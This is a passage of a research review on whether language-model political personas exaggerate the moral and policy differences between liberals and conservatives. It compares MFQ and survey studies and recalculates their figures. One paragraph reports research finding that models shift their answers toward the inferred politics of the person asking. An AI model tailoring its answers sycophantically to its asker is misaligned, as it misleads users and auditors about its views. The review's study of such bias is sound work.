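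The measured distance between human conservatives and progressives may be too small for a fair comparison. Participants placed themselves on a line from conservative to progressive, and many chose the middle. Depending on where the researchers divided the line, the "conservatives" may include people who are barely conservative, while the prompt describes someone who definitely is. This could explain some of the difference between the personas and the participants, but it seems unlikely to explain a factor of four. Kim and colleagues also used only one wording for their personas and acknowledge that others need testing.

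### Do newer models exaggerate less?

All these models are old by 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of Jeoung and colleagues' experiment on models from that year. The closest check uses policy questions and biographical personas. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, then asked the models the survey's questions. The three surveys covered topics such as climate policy, taxes, abortion, gun control and federal spending.

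The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was wider than the human gap in every case. It was 1.4 to 1.8 times as wide for Qwen3.8, depending on the survey, and 1.6 to 1.8 times as wide for Google's Gemma 4. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three, exaggerated the gap most, at 2.2 times. When Bang and colleagues compared two random samples of real people in the same way, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.09, so sampling error cannot explain the excess.

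GPT-6.1 Sol's answers also varied the least within each party, with a standard deviation 41 percent of the human figure. Because the gap between the parties was also wider than among people, party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in the model's answers as in people's. But Bang and colleagues tested this model on only one survey and had it answer all the questions for a persona at once, while the two open models answered each question separately. Seeing all the questions together may have made GPT-6.1 Sol's answers more consistent with one another.

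These factors are lower than the 2.0 to 3.4 that older models produced on the election survey. Newer models may exaggerate less, but the two studies also differ in their questions, the age of their human data and whether the model played a person or described a party. At most, the comparison suggests that newer models still exaggerate. Chen and colleagues likewise found that politics was far more decisive in Claude Haiku 4.5's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the General Social Survey than it is in people's answers.

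Bang and colleagues could remove the excess gap by adjusting the simulated answers to match published results for Democrats, independents and Republicans. This guarantees a match, but it requires the real answers that the simulation was supposed to supply. Another option is to tell the model less about a person's politics. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) tried this in a simulated social network, mainly with GPT-4o mini, and measured how much more warmly the simulated users felt towards their own party than towards the other. With full partisan personas, the difference was larger than in survey data. Removing some details from the personas reduced it, but removing more made it smaller than in the survey data.

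## Are conservatives simulated less accurately than liberals?

Conservative personas are sometimes less accurate than liberal ones. Münker found them clearly less accurate on the MFQ, but in the Moral Machine experiment, GPT-4o's conservative persona was closer to real conservatives than its progressive persona was to real progressives. Some of the apparent conflict arises because researchers have asked two different questions: which group a model's default answers resemble, and how well a persona matches the group it names.

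### Three studies that seem to conflict

For *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the MFQ to Google's PaLM and four versions of GPT-3. They asked each question 50 times, took the most common answer and calculated the five foundation scores. They added up the absolute differences between those scores and a human group's averages, so a total distance of 1 means the scores differ from the group's by 0.2 points on average. The human data came from 1,613 visitors to Project Implicit, 7,226 Americans who had used YourMorals.org and 478 South Korean students.

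Without a persona, the GPT-3 model DaVinci2 was at a distance of 1.23 from the Project Implicit conservatives and 4.03 from the liberals. The instruction "You are politically conservative" roughly doubled its distance from conservatives, to 2.44. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that this persona gave less weight to fairness, which real conservatives value highly. They suggested that the model might have learned "a sort of caricature of political conservatism" from its training data.

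That suggestion is consistent with how the personas behaved in a simulated conversation with a fundraiser for Save the Children. The conservative persona usually refused to donate and gave $24 on average, compared with $96 for the liberal persona and $93 for the model without a persona. However, Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which American conservatives donated more than liberals.

The conservative persona was about as accurate as the liberal one, which was a distance of 2.53 from the Project Implicit liberals. Measured against the YourMorals participants, the conservative persona was slightly less accurate, with a distance of 2.90 compared with 2.60 for the liberal persona. Without a persona, the model came surprisingly close to conservatives.

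In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu used a version of GPT-3.5 that Abdulhai and colleagues had also tested. They ran it about 1,000 times on 15 relevance items, three for each foundation, and compared its averages with those of 21,933 liberals and 4,128 conservatives from an earlier survey.

They began each run by asking the model about its own politics, rather than giving it a political persona. In 99.6 percent of runs it chose "strongly conservative", the last option on the list. When they reversed the list, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3 percent, so it was evidently responding to the order of the options. The politics it chose made little difference to its foundation scores, none of which differed by more than 0.2 points between the two versions.

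By the same measure of distance, the runs in which the model chose "liberal" were 2.92 from human conservatives and 3.34 from human liberals. On two other measures, these runs were closest to moderates, but closer to conservatives than to liberals. These results reflect the model's default answers more than its ability to simulate a liberal.

Münker did test personas, giving label prompts to twelve open models and using the same three human samples as Abdulhai and colleagues. On average, the liberal personas were 0.665 from real liberals, and the conservative personas were 0.972 from real conservatives. The paper's text describes these figures as mean squared errors, but the caption of its results table describes them as absolute differences. The caption is almost certainly right, given the pattern of results discussed below. The figures are averages over the five foundations, so they must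 be multiplied by five, giving 3.3 and 4.9, to be compared with the distances above.

The next table separates the human samples, using averages calculated from Münker's results for individual models.

| Human sample | Liberal personas' distance from liberals | Conservative personas' distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Project Implicit | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| YourMorals | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| South Korean students | 0.76 | 1.12 |

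The conservative personas did worse in every sample, but the difference was small among the American YourMorals participants. The difference also depended on the model. With Llama 2 and the older of two Gemma models, the conservative persona was more accurate than the liberal one in all three samples.

The mistake in Münker's example prompt, which rules out answers of 0, probably doesn't explain why conservatives were simulated less accurately, because it should have reduced accuracy more for the liberal personas. His conclusions about how much answers varied between runs rest on an incomplete set of models, since the paper describes twelve but its table of variances lists only seven.

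GPT-3's answers were closer to those of the Project Implicit conservatives when it was told to be moderate than when it was told to be conservative, with distances of 1.77 and 2.44 respectively. At least eight of Münker's twelve models showed the same pattern. The word "conservative" often moved the answers past those of real conservatives, or away from them in some other way.

### Can a model look conservative by accident?

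Real conservatives score fairly high and fairly evenly across moral concerns, so a model that gave nearly the same answer to every question could resemble them without representing anything about their views.

Abdulhai and colleagues partly make this argument. They point out that GPT-3 weighted the foundations more evenly without a persona than with the liberal one, which helps explain its similarity to conservatives. Park and colleagues likewise note that their model rated all the foundations highly. Neither team tested whether an even profile would be enough by itself to make a model resemble conservatives.

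We can test this with an imaginary respondent who answers 3 to every item, meaning "somewhat relevant" or "slightly agree". The calculation is our inference from published averages, and neither paper reports it. For Project Implicit, we used the 2012 averages given earlier instead of the 2009 sample that Abdulhai and colleagues used, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable.

| Respondent | Human sample | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
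|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without a persona | Project Implicit, 2009 | 4.03 | 1.23 |
| Answers 3 to everything | Project Implicit, 2012 | 3.92 | 1.03 |
| GPT-3.5, self-described liberal | Park and colleagues' comparison sample | 3.34 | 2.92 |
| Answers 3 to everything | Park and colleagues' comparison sample | 5.59 | 1.26 |

The imaginary respondent is about as close to each group as GPT-3 was, and slightly closer to conservatives. On this evidence, we can infer almost nothing about GPT-3's politics from its resemblance to conservatives. Random answers would also look conservative, because they would average about 2.5 on every foundation, and in Park and colleagues' sample a constant answer above about 2.2 is closer to conservatives than to liberals.

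GPT-3.5's results need a different explanation, because its profile was far from flat. The table shows its average relevance scores in the runs where it called itself liberal.

| Foundation | GPT-3.5 | Human liberals | Human conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.02 | 3.93 | 3.48 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.04 | 3.44 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 2.06 | 3.03 |
| Authority | 3.36 | 1.88 | 2.81 |
| Purity | 2.88 | 1.44 | 2.88 |

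The model's scores were close to liberals' on harm, fairness and loyalty, but close to or above conservatives' on authority and purity. It was closer to conservatives overall because its large differences from liberals on authority and purity outweighed several moderate differences from conservatives. Park and colleagues describe the result as "right-leaning", but neither group shows this pattern. The model's loyalty score was below the middle of the scale, so it did not rate everything highly either.

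A tendency to agree could still have raised some of these scores. The MFQ cannot detect this tendency well because it has no reverse-scored items, so a model that agreed with every statement would score high on all five foundations.

There is some evidence against a general tendency for models to agree with statements whatever their content, as people tend to do in surveys. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models thousands of questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, the models gave more "no" answers to the yes-or-no questions, and most did so even when "no" meant agreement.

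Rating moral concerns is a different task from classifying contract clauses, so Braun's result does not rule out a tendency to agree with items on the MFQ. Rewording half the items so that agreement lowers the score would test for this directly. The questionnaire's item about being good at math is a cruder check, because a model that rates everything as morally relevant would rate that item highly too.

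### In which direction do conservative personas err?

The possible causes of inaccurate conservative personas would produce different errors. If a model has learned a stereotype from what other people write about conservatives, it should understate their concern for harm and fairness and overstate their concern for the binding foundations. If the model's default answers are liberal and the persona changes them too little, it should make the opposite errors.

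| Suspected cause | Conservative persona's harm and fairness scores | Its loyalty, authority and purity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in the training text | Too low | Too high |
| Pull of a liberal default | Too high | Too low |
| Tendency to rate everything highly | Too high | Too high |

A total distance hides these differences because it treats a score that is a point too high the same as one that is a point too low. Münker does not report the separate foundation scores, but his distances give some indication of them.

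With five of his models, the conservative persona was 0.37 closer to YourMorals moderates than to liberals, and another 0.35 closer to conservatives than to moderates. These differences were the same for all five models, even though their distances from conservatives ranged from 0.89 to 1.50. In each of the other two human samples, the differences between groups were also the same across these models.

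Unlike squared errors, absolute differences would produce this pattern if the persona scored above every human group on every foundation. Each distance would then be the persona's overall average minus the group's, so the steps would depend only on the human data. This is the most likely explanation, but only the separate scores could confirm it.

If so, these five conservative personas cared more about harm and fairness than real liberals did, so they were not caricatures of conservatives who lack compassion. On average, their scores were 0.75 to 1.36 points higher than those of the Project Implicit conservatives, which is mostly a level shift. This matches the third row of the table. It also explains how a tendency to rate everything highly can both help and hurt accuracy, since a steady answer of 3 is close to conservatives' answers but a steady answer well above 4 is not close to anyone's.

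The GPT-3 results fit the stereotype explanation better, since the conservative persona put less weight on fairness and usually refused to give to charity. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* provides an example outside moral questionnaires, from a simulated social network. Republican users remained more reluctant than Democratic ones to follow people from the other party after the researchers removed party membership and voting behaviour from the personas. Recent experiments with people have found no such difference between the parties.

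It is harder to show that this stereotype came from liberals writing about conservatives. Liberals were the least accurate about conservatives in the 2012 experiment, and *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports a similar imbalance between the parties. Models trained mostly on liberal text might therefore learn a distorted picture of conservatives. But conservatives also exaggerated their own side's views, so a model could learn some of the stereotype from conservative writers.

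In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning content in every training dataset they examined. This makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't establish it, because a left-leaning article about taxes may not describe conservatives at all. Researchers could test the explanation by training two otherwise identical models, one on conservatives' own statements and one on liberals' descriptions of conservatives, and comparing the resulting conservative personas.

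### The default lean of recent models

Newer models' default answers look more liberal than GPT-3's did. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested 21 models from six companies without personas. The models rated 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Kirgis then compared their ratings with those of a sample of Americans.

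On average, the models judged violations of harm and fairness more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The largest difference was on loyalty. This pattern is better evidence of a liberal lean than MFQ scores close to those of liberals would be, because a model that simply chose high numbers would have rated every kind of violation too harshly.

Almost every company's larger, more capable models were further from the human ratings, in the liberal direction, than its smaller ones. Kirgis suggests that the models may give loyalty less weight because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. He did not test this, and he cautions that the comparison uses a single human sample.

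Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, reached a similar conclusion without a questionnaire. They put eight models through 20 political scenarios, including one about a minimum wage increase, and raised the pressure in stages to make the models take a side. Three other language models scored the replies from −100 (completely conservative) to 100 (completely liberal). Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, not significantly different from zero.

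Those scores may overstate the lean, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced reply 15.5 instead of 0. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) also reports that recent studies have confirmed a left lean, but a smaller one than earlier tests found, and that small changes in question format can shift it considerably.

A liberal default makes conservative personas inaccurate only if it persists after the model receives the persona. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models often gave left-leaning answers even when the prompt was meant to bring out conservative views. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), in which models played individual politicians, also reports a centre-left bias. This bias affected how well the models predicted votes and how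 well they kept to a politician's position when shown a debate with the opposite arguments.

Other evidence suggests that models shift readily to the right when prompted. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a conservative cue in the prompt shifted models' answers several times further than a progressive cue did. One explanation is that models with left-leaning defaults have less room to move left. The paper studies how models adapt to the person who seems to be asking, rather than how they play a role, but its results make it unlikely that models generally resist conservative instructions.

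A large shift can still be inaccurate. If a model's default answers are further from conservatives' than from liberals', its conservative persona has to shift them further, which leaves more room to stop short or overshoot. Münker's conservative personas mostly seem to have overshot, so staying too close to a liberal default cannot be their main problem.

### Does later training cause the lean?

Researchers can look for the source of a lean by comparing a base model with a version tuned on instructions or people's ratings. If only the tuned version has the lean, the tuning probably caused it. If both versions have it, the text used to train the base model is a more likely source.

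Some comparisons point to later training. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which models tuned to follow instructions leaned further left than their base versions. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* describes one possible mechanism, a 2024 finding that training for truthfulness strengthened left-leaning tendencies in larger models. Kirgis also found that models from the same company tended to resemble one another. Companies differ in both how they tune their models and what training text they choose, so he does not claim to have identified the cause.

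The two DaVinci versions of GPT-3 also show why the measure matters. Abdulhai and colleagues believed that the newer one, DaVinci3, had been trained on human feedback, and suggested that this might have corrected a slight conservative bias. DaVinci3 was further from the Project Implicit conservatives than DaVinci2 was (2.77 versus 1.23), but both were 4.03 from the liberals. A less even profile could by itself produce that greater distance from conservatives. On the YourMorals data, however, DaVinci3 was closer to liberals than DaVinci2 was (3.87 versus 4.83).

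More direct comparisons suggest that tuning often changes little. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compares base and tuned versions of two Llama 3.1 models and one OLMo model on seven political questions. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it sometimes reversed the lean, as on stay-at-home parenting. Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation between the political positions in training data and those of the models. Most base models already showed this correlation, and it remained after tuning. This supports the view that the lean comes mainly from the text the models were first trained on, though a correlation cannot prove it.

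Khetan and Khetan report nearly identical scores for a "base" and a tuned Qwen model, 25.7 and 26.1. The "base" label is doubtful, so these scores may not be further evidence that tuning has little effect. Another table lists the two models as "Qwen A22B" and "Qwen A22B-2507", which look like the names of an earlier and a later release. The "base" model also followed detailed role-play instructions, which is more typical of a tuned model.

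All these comparisons concern default answers, so they don't show whether tuning makes conservative personas worse. Jeoung and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2, but many of the base version's answers were unusable. The base Llama and OLMo models in *Leveraging In-Context Learning* also did not answer "yes" or "no" until the prompt included worked examples. A fair test would give both versions the same examples and the same liberal and conservative personas, and report all five foundation scores for each.

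## Does a demographic biography make a persona more faithful?

A biography does not reliably make a political persona more faithful. In the most direct test on moral questions, conservative personas with biographies were much less accurate than those with only a political label. On other survey questions, a few demographic facts can bring a model's answers closer to people's, but longer descriptions have added little. Politics also tends to affect models' answers far more than it affects people's.

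### Labels and biographies on the same moral statements

In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate their agreement with moral statements from the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, such as "If I saw a mother slapping her child, I would be outraged." The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an open model with few safety restrictions. Each model answered without a persona, with a political label and as a series of invented people.

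In the label prompt, the team asked for the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". For the biographies, the team used Pew Research Center surveys to find the traits most characteristic of each side, and wrote 14 liberal and 14 conservative personas based on them. One conservative is Ruth Coleman, "a 55-year-old small-town diner waitress in rural Mississippi", who relies on her Protestant church and worries about her tips. One liberal is a 35-year-old urban planner in Seattle, an atheist who organizes art festivals and was just promoted.

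The biographies printed in the paper never state the person's politics, but the paper in places describes this condition as a persona combined with a political identity. It is therefore unclear whether the models also saw a political label.

The table shows how many points each persona's scores differed from those of real liberals or conservatives. Positive numbers mean the persona scored too high. The table reverses five of the published signs, which appear to be wrong because the paper's other differences add up only with the signs reversed.

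| Foundation | Liberal label | Conservative label | Liberal biographies | Conservative biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.09 | 0.63 | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.16 | 1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | 0.44 | −0.54 | 1.38 |
| Purity | 0.03 | 0.49 | −0.15 | 1.38 |
| Average size of error | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

The labels brought the models' scores closest to those of real people on both sides, but only the liberal label made much difference. Without a persona, the models' scores differed from real liberals' by 0.88 points on average and from real conservatives' by 0.70. The liberal label cut the gap with liberals to 0.16, while the conservative label cut the gap with conservatives only to 0.63. The models agreed strongly with all kinds of statement by default, and the conservative label significantly changed only their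 fairness score. The instruction not to emphasize ideology may have weakened the conservative label, but even with that instruction, the liberal label lowered the authority and purity scores by more than 1.5 points each.

The biographies lowered the conservative personas' scores for harm and fairness, which had been too high, bringing them closer to real conservatives' scores. But they also raised the scores for loyalty, authority and purity, which were already too high. The standardized difference from real conservatives reached 2.3 on purity and 2.6 on authority, the largest in the study. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that the models amplify a cultural stereotype of conservatives, but say more research is needed to confirm this.

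These two standardized differences make the errors look larger than they are. An error of 1.13 points on loyalty gives a standardized difference of 0.89, while an error of 1.38 points on purity gives 2.3. The divisor must therefore have been much smaller on purity, which means that the biographical personas' answers were too similar to one another. With the divisors from the conservative label's results, the differences would be about 1.4 on purity and 1.5 on authority, which still puts the conservative personas too far from real conservatives.

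### How much did the biographies widen the gap?

The paper compares each persona with the real group it represents, so it does not report the gap between the simulated liberals and conservatives. We can calculate that gap from the published differences. A positive gap in the table below means that the simulated groups differ in the same direction as the real ones.

| Foundation | Real gap | Gap with labels | Gap with biographies |
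|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Purity | 1.04 | 1.50 | 2.57 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.50 |

The average exaggeration factor is 1.2 with labels and 2.2 with biographies. With labels, the models nearly erased the differences between liberals and conservatives on harm and fairness but enlarged those on the binding foundations, and these errors partly cancel out in the average. Biographies widened the simulated gap on all five foundations, bringing it closer to the real gap on harm and fairness but much further from it on the other three.

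The real gaps in this table may be too small for a fair comparison with the models. They closely match the Project Implicit visitors' averages over both parts of the MFQ, but the models seem to have answered only statements like those in the judgements part. In that part, real liberals and conservatives differed by about 1.2 points on authority and 1.4 on purity. Measured against those gaps, the biographies still exaggerate, but by a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.4 on authority and 1.8 instead of 2.5 on purity.

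The response scale runs from 1 to 6 in the text but from 0 to 5 in the final prompt. If the team compared model answers on one scale with human answers on the other, every error in the first table would be off by a point. This is unlikely, because answers under the liberal label closely match those of real liberals, and the extra point would have had to cancel a real error of about a point on all five foundations. Such a shift would not affect the gaps in any case.

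### Who were the fourteen conservatives?

The biographies are not a representative sample of liberals and conservatives. All 14 conservatives live in rural areas or small towns, and 12 of their descriptions mention church or faith. All 14 liberals are secular, and most are students or young professionals in large cities. One liberal lives in Singapore and another in Vancouver, although the personas are meant to reflect American politics.

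Real liberals and conservatives are much more mixed. Many liberals go to church and many conservatives live in suburbs, which brings the two groups' averages closer together. A simulation that leaves these people out would probably overstate the gap, even if the model answered perfectly for every person described. The overstatement is likely to be worst on purity, because some purity statements concern chastity and the body, and religion separates the two sets of personas almost completely.

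So Ruth Coleman should be compared with churchgoing waitresses of her age in the rural South, who may care more about authority and purity than the average conservative visitor to a psychology website. The size of the error also depends on the human sample. On a scale from 0 to 5, the conservative biographies averaged about 4.6 on authority. Conservatives on the website averaged 3.6 in the judgements part, but those in the national survey averaged about 4.0 on a shorter set of items. Part of the error could therefore come from the choice of comparison group. Measuring how much would require moral scores from people who match the biographies.

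The researchers also rated seven of the conservative personas as "highly representative", meaning that the description included at least seven typical traits, but only three of the liberal ones. This probably doesn't explain why the conservative personas did worse, because the average number of traits was almost the same, 6.3 for conservatives and 6.2 for liberals. The classification of at least one persona is uncertain, since Maria Elena Torres, a Catholic seamstress in rural New Mexico, appears as a liberal in the main text and as a conservative in the appendix.

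### Testing a profile against a simple table

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues combined many traits in each portrait, so their results can't show how much weight a model gives to any one of them. Chen and colleagues measured the weight of individual traits for ordinary survey questions. Their manuscript, which is still under peer review, covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the General Social Survey, they listed a real respondent's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, and asked the model how that person would answer. They did the same with the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, but those profiles included the person's country and left out politics.

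They compared the models with predictors that don't use a language model. The main one, the demographic lookup, gives the most common answer among real people with the same education, race, sex and political views. A stronger one, logistic regression, is a standard statistical method that weighs all the characteristics in the profile. On the American survey, the regression got 62.2 percent of answers right, while the lookup and the best language model both got 58.9 percent. On the World Values Survey, the lookup got 38.8 percent right, while the language models got between 17 and 28 percent.

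The simple predictors had an advantage because they had learned from thousands of real answers to the same questions, which someone simulating a new survey would not have. Still, no model beat the American lookup, even when Chen and colleagues gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. The lookup ignores age, region and party, so a model that understood how those details change a person's views might have beaten it.

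The wording of the profile also mattered, even when the information in it stayed the same. When the researchers rewrote the list of characteristics as a sentence describing a person, about 9 percent of the two Claude models' answers to the American survey changed, compared with 1 to 3 percent when they repeated the same prompt.

### Politics as destiny

Chen and colleagues measure stereotyping as the model's η² (the share of variance explained) minus the human η². The median difference was positive for every model, and ranged from about 0.03 to 0.14 when the models gave a single answer.

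Small medians are weak evidence, because the small samples alone could produce an index of about 0.06 for political views. This bias is smaller for characteristics with fewer categories, such as sex. Chen and colleagues made their confidence intervals by resampling the same respondents, which does not remove the bias.

The largest results are far larger than this bias could produce. One question is whether it is better for the man to work and the woman to look after the home and family. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in real people's answers and between 60 and 69 percent in the models'. The human answers date from 2016 to 2024, so old data cannot explain this gap, though it might for the similar question Jeoung and colleagues used. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's answers and up to 67 percent in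 the models'.

The American part of the index has only three questions, on gender roles, happiness and banks, and the gender-role question is the closest to a moral issue. The survey's questions on abortion, the death penalty, marijuana and gun permits have answers without a natural order, so Chen and colleagues covered them only with Cramér's V, the measure for unordered categories. Across all ten questions, the median excess was 0.15 for Sonnet and 0.11 for Haiku. Chen and colleagues do not report separate results for the four moral and legal issues, so the models may have stereotyped some of them much more than others.

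The World Values Survey questions include two explicitly moral ones, on whether it is justifiable to claim benefits one is not entitled to and to avoid paying a fare. When the researchers grouped respondents by country, the two Claude models and the larger Llama showed significant stereotyping on nearly all the questions in this survey. These were national stereotypes, however, since the profiles did not include whether respondents were liberal or conservative.

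### Wider gaps or less disagreement within groups?

The index is a difference between variance shares, so it cannot separate too wide a gap between groups from too little spread within them. On gender roles, the differences between political groups, relative to the spread within them, were roughly four times as large in the models as among people. Chen and colleagues report neither the group averages nor the standard deviations for this question, so we cannot tell how much each error contributed.

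They also measured the gap by comparing the highest and lowest group shares, and they summarize the exaggeration as two- to fourfold. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across all the models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the human gap.

These factors are probably too high because the groups are so small. Suppose 14 simulated people answer in each of seven political categories, and each person has an even chance of giving a high answer. The largest and smallest shares of high answers will then differ by about 36 percentage points on average, even though the categories are identical. Some gaps are still too wide to be due to chance. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, answers differed across education levels by less than 5 points among real people and by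 74 points in Sonnet's simulation.

Bang and colleagues measured both errors separately, using profiles similar to those in the American survey. With Qwen, the standard deviation within each party was 83 to 91 percent of the human one, so most of the stereotyping came from the excess gap between the parties. With Gemma, it was only 56 to 63 percent, and the two errors contributed about equally. If the models Chen and colleagues tested behave the same way, their high index values reflect both wider gaps between groups and less disagreement within them, in proportions that differ by model.

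### Do larger models stereotype less?

In Chen and colleagues' results, they don't. The table gives the median index when the models had to choose a single answer.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.107 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.051 | 0.136 |

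The larger model of each pair has the higher index on both surveys, but this doesn't prove that size causes stereotyping. There are only two pairs, and on the American survey the medians for Haiku and the larger Llama cover fewer comparisons than the medians for the other two models. A small model can also score low because it makes more random errors, which add variation that politics does not explain. The smallest Llama had the lowest index and was also the least accurate model on the American survey, with 49.6 percent of single answers correct. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model that Bang and colleagues tested, also showed the most stereotyping, though in a different question format.

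Asking for probabilities didn't solve the problem either. When the models estimated how likely a person was to choose each answer, their combined estimates were much closer to the population's real distribution of answers. But Sonnet's index on the American survey rose from 0.081 to 0.104. A simulated public can therefore match the overall result of a poll and still be divided too neatly by politics.

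### Why more detail can make a persona worse

Typical details all point in the same direction. Suppose that half the population is conservative, and that living in a rural area, being Protestant, being over 50 and lacking a degree are each twice as common among conservatives as among liberals. Someone with one of these traits has a 67 percent chance of being conservative. If the traits were independent, someone with all four would have a 94 percent chance. But the traits overlap, since older people are more often religious, so the fourth trait adds less information than the first. A model that treats them as independent will overestimate the chance that the person is conservative.

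Overconfidence of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Real liberals on the website averaged about 2.4 on authority and real conservatives about 3.2, over both parts of the MFQ. If a model only overestimated the probability that someone is conservative, it would never put that person above 3.2, but the biographical personas averaged 4.6. The models may have treated each additional trait as a sign of stronger conservatism. They may also have been partly right, if people with all those traits do care more about authority. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues propose testing simpler personas to find out which details matter. Their personas contain between four and nine typical traits, so comparing the shortest lists with the longest would be a useful start.

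Some biographies contain opinions as well as facts. In one, Ruth Coleman has learned to ignore talk of "modernizing" her town. In another, a young factory worker's father tells him he is working "like a real man should". Such sentences indicate what sort of conservative the model should play. They may explain some of the high authority scores, which a description limited to age, job and religion might not have produced.

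A description does not necessarily push a persona towards the political side it is supposed to represent. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the MFQ scores of models playing many different characters. One description raised authority and purity, as a conservative stereotype would. Another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of the foundations. The paper picked out these three because their effects were unusually large, but they show that a biography can change a persona's moral scores in ways other than making it more liberal or more conservative.

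Personas can move left when a language model writes their details. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began with only the age, sex, race and state of simulated Americans, drawn from census data. Models then added more and more invented detail, from income and occupation to free descriptions, and each version was used to simulate presidential elections. The plain census personas came closest to the real results. As the descriptions grew, the simulated voters moved left, until every state voted Democratic in one simulation of the 2024 election. The added text was also more positive in tone. Smith-Vaniz's personas took on the slant of whoever chose the details too, but the conservatives' traits were chosen for being conservative, so more detail moved them right.

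### Which details help?

Basic demographic facts sometimes make a model's answers more accurate than using no persona. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put eight policy questions from Korean surveys to GPT-6 Sol and compared its answers with the national results. Without a persona, the share choosing a given position was off by an average of 41 percentage points. Telling the model that it was a Korean citizen reduced the error to 39 points, and adding four demographic facts reduced it to 30. With a full life description, the error was 31 points.

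The average stayed stable, but answers to single questions changed a lot. On one question about climate technology, 76 percent of the personas with only demographic facts chose the first position, compared with 12 percent of those with full descriptions and 51 percent of real Koreans. The full descriptions changed the answers without making them more accurate overall. The full personas also failed to reproduce the differences between demographic groups. When one group of real people favoured a position more than another group did, the personas showed the same difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and the reverse in 51. These questions concern the environment and the birth rate, so the results don't show how well the model would simulate the much better-known divide between American liberals and conservatives.

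Details that break the stereotype may be more useful than details that confirm it. Bang and colleagues gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and, in many cases, some issues on which the person was more liberal or more conservative than others with the same politics. They measured how strongly a persona's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were correlated. After adjusting Qwen's answers to match each party's published results and to be about as consistent as people's, they found that these correlations were 1.66 times the human level with plain demographic profiles, 1.65 times with life stories and 1.10 times with the stated deviations. Hobbies and daily routines, which added just as much text, did not help nearly as much as the deviations.

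Backstories can seem to help when researchers don't adjust for consistency. Real people who answered the same survey twice, ten days apart, moved to the other side of the scale on 8 percent of questions. Qwen did so 15 to 18 percent of the time with backstories and other common remedies, such as an instruction to avoid following the party line. Much of the added variety, which looks like the disagreement found in a real group, comes from individual personas changing their answers.

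The random deviations that Bang and colleagues assigned made the group as a whole more realistic, but they did not make any persona a more accurate portrait of a particular person. Information about what someone thinks is more promising for that. A respondent's earlier answers can show that a rural churchgoer cares little about authority, which her age, job and religion cannot. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas based on people's answers to earlier questions on similar subjects became more accurate as the researchers added more answers, although it measured accuracy by demographic group rather than person by person.

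## Is the models' exaggeration the same as people's?

On the MFQ, language models and people exaggerate the gap between liberals and conservatives by similar amounts, but they make different errors. People underestimate how much conservatives care about suffering, while most of the models get this about right but overestimate how much liberals care. On policy questions, models exaggerate more than people do. They also predict sharp partisan differences in how people interpret inkblots, although real Democrats and Republicans seem to give much the same answers.

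### The size of the error on moral questions

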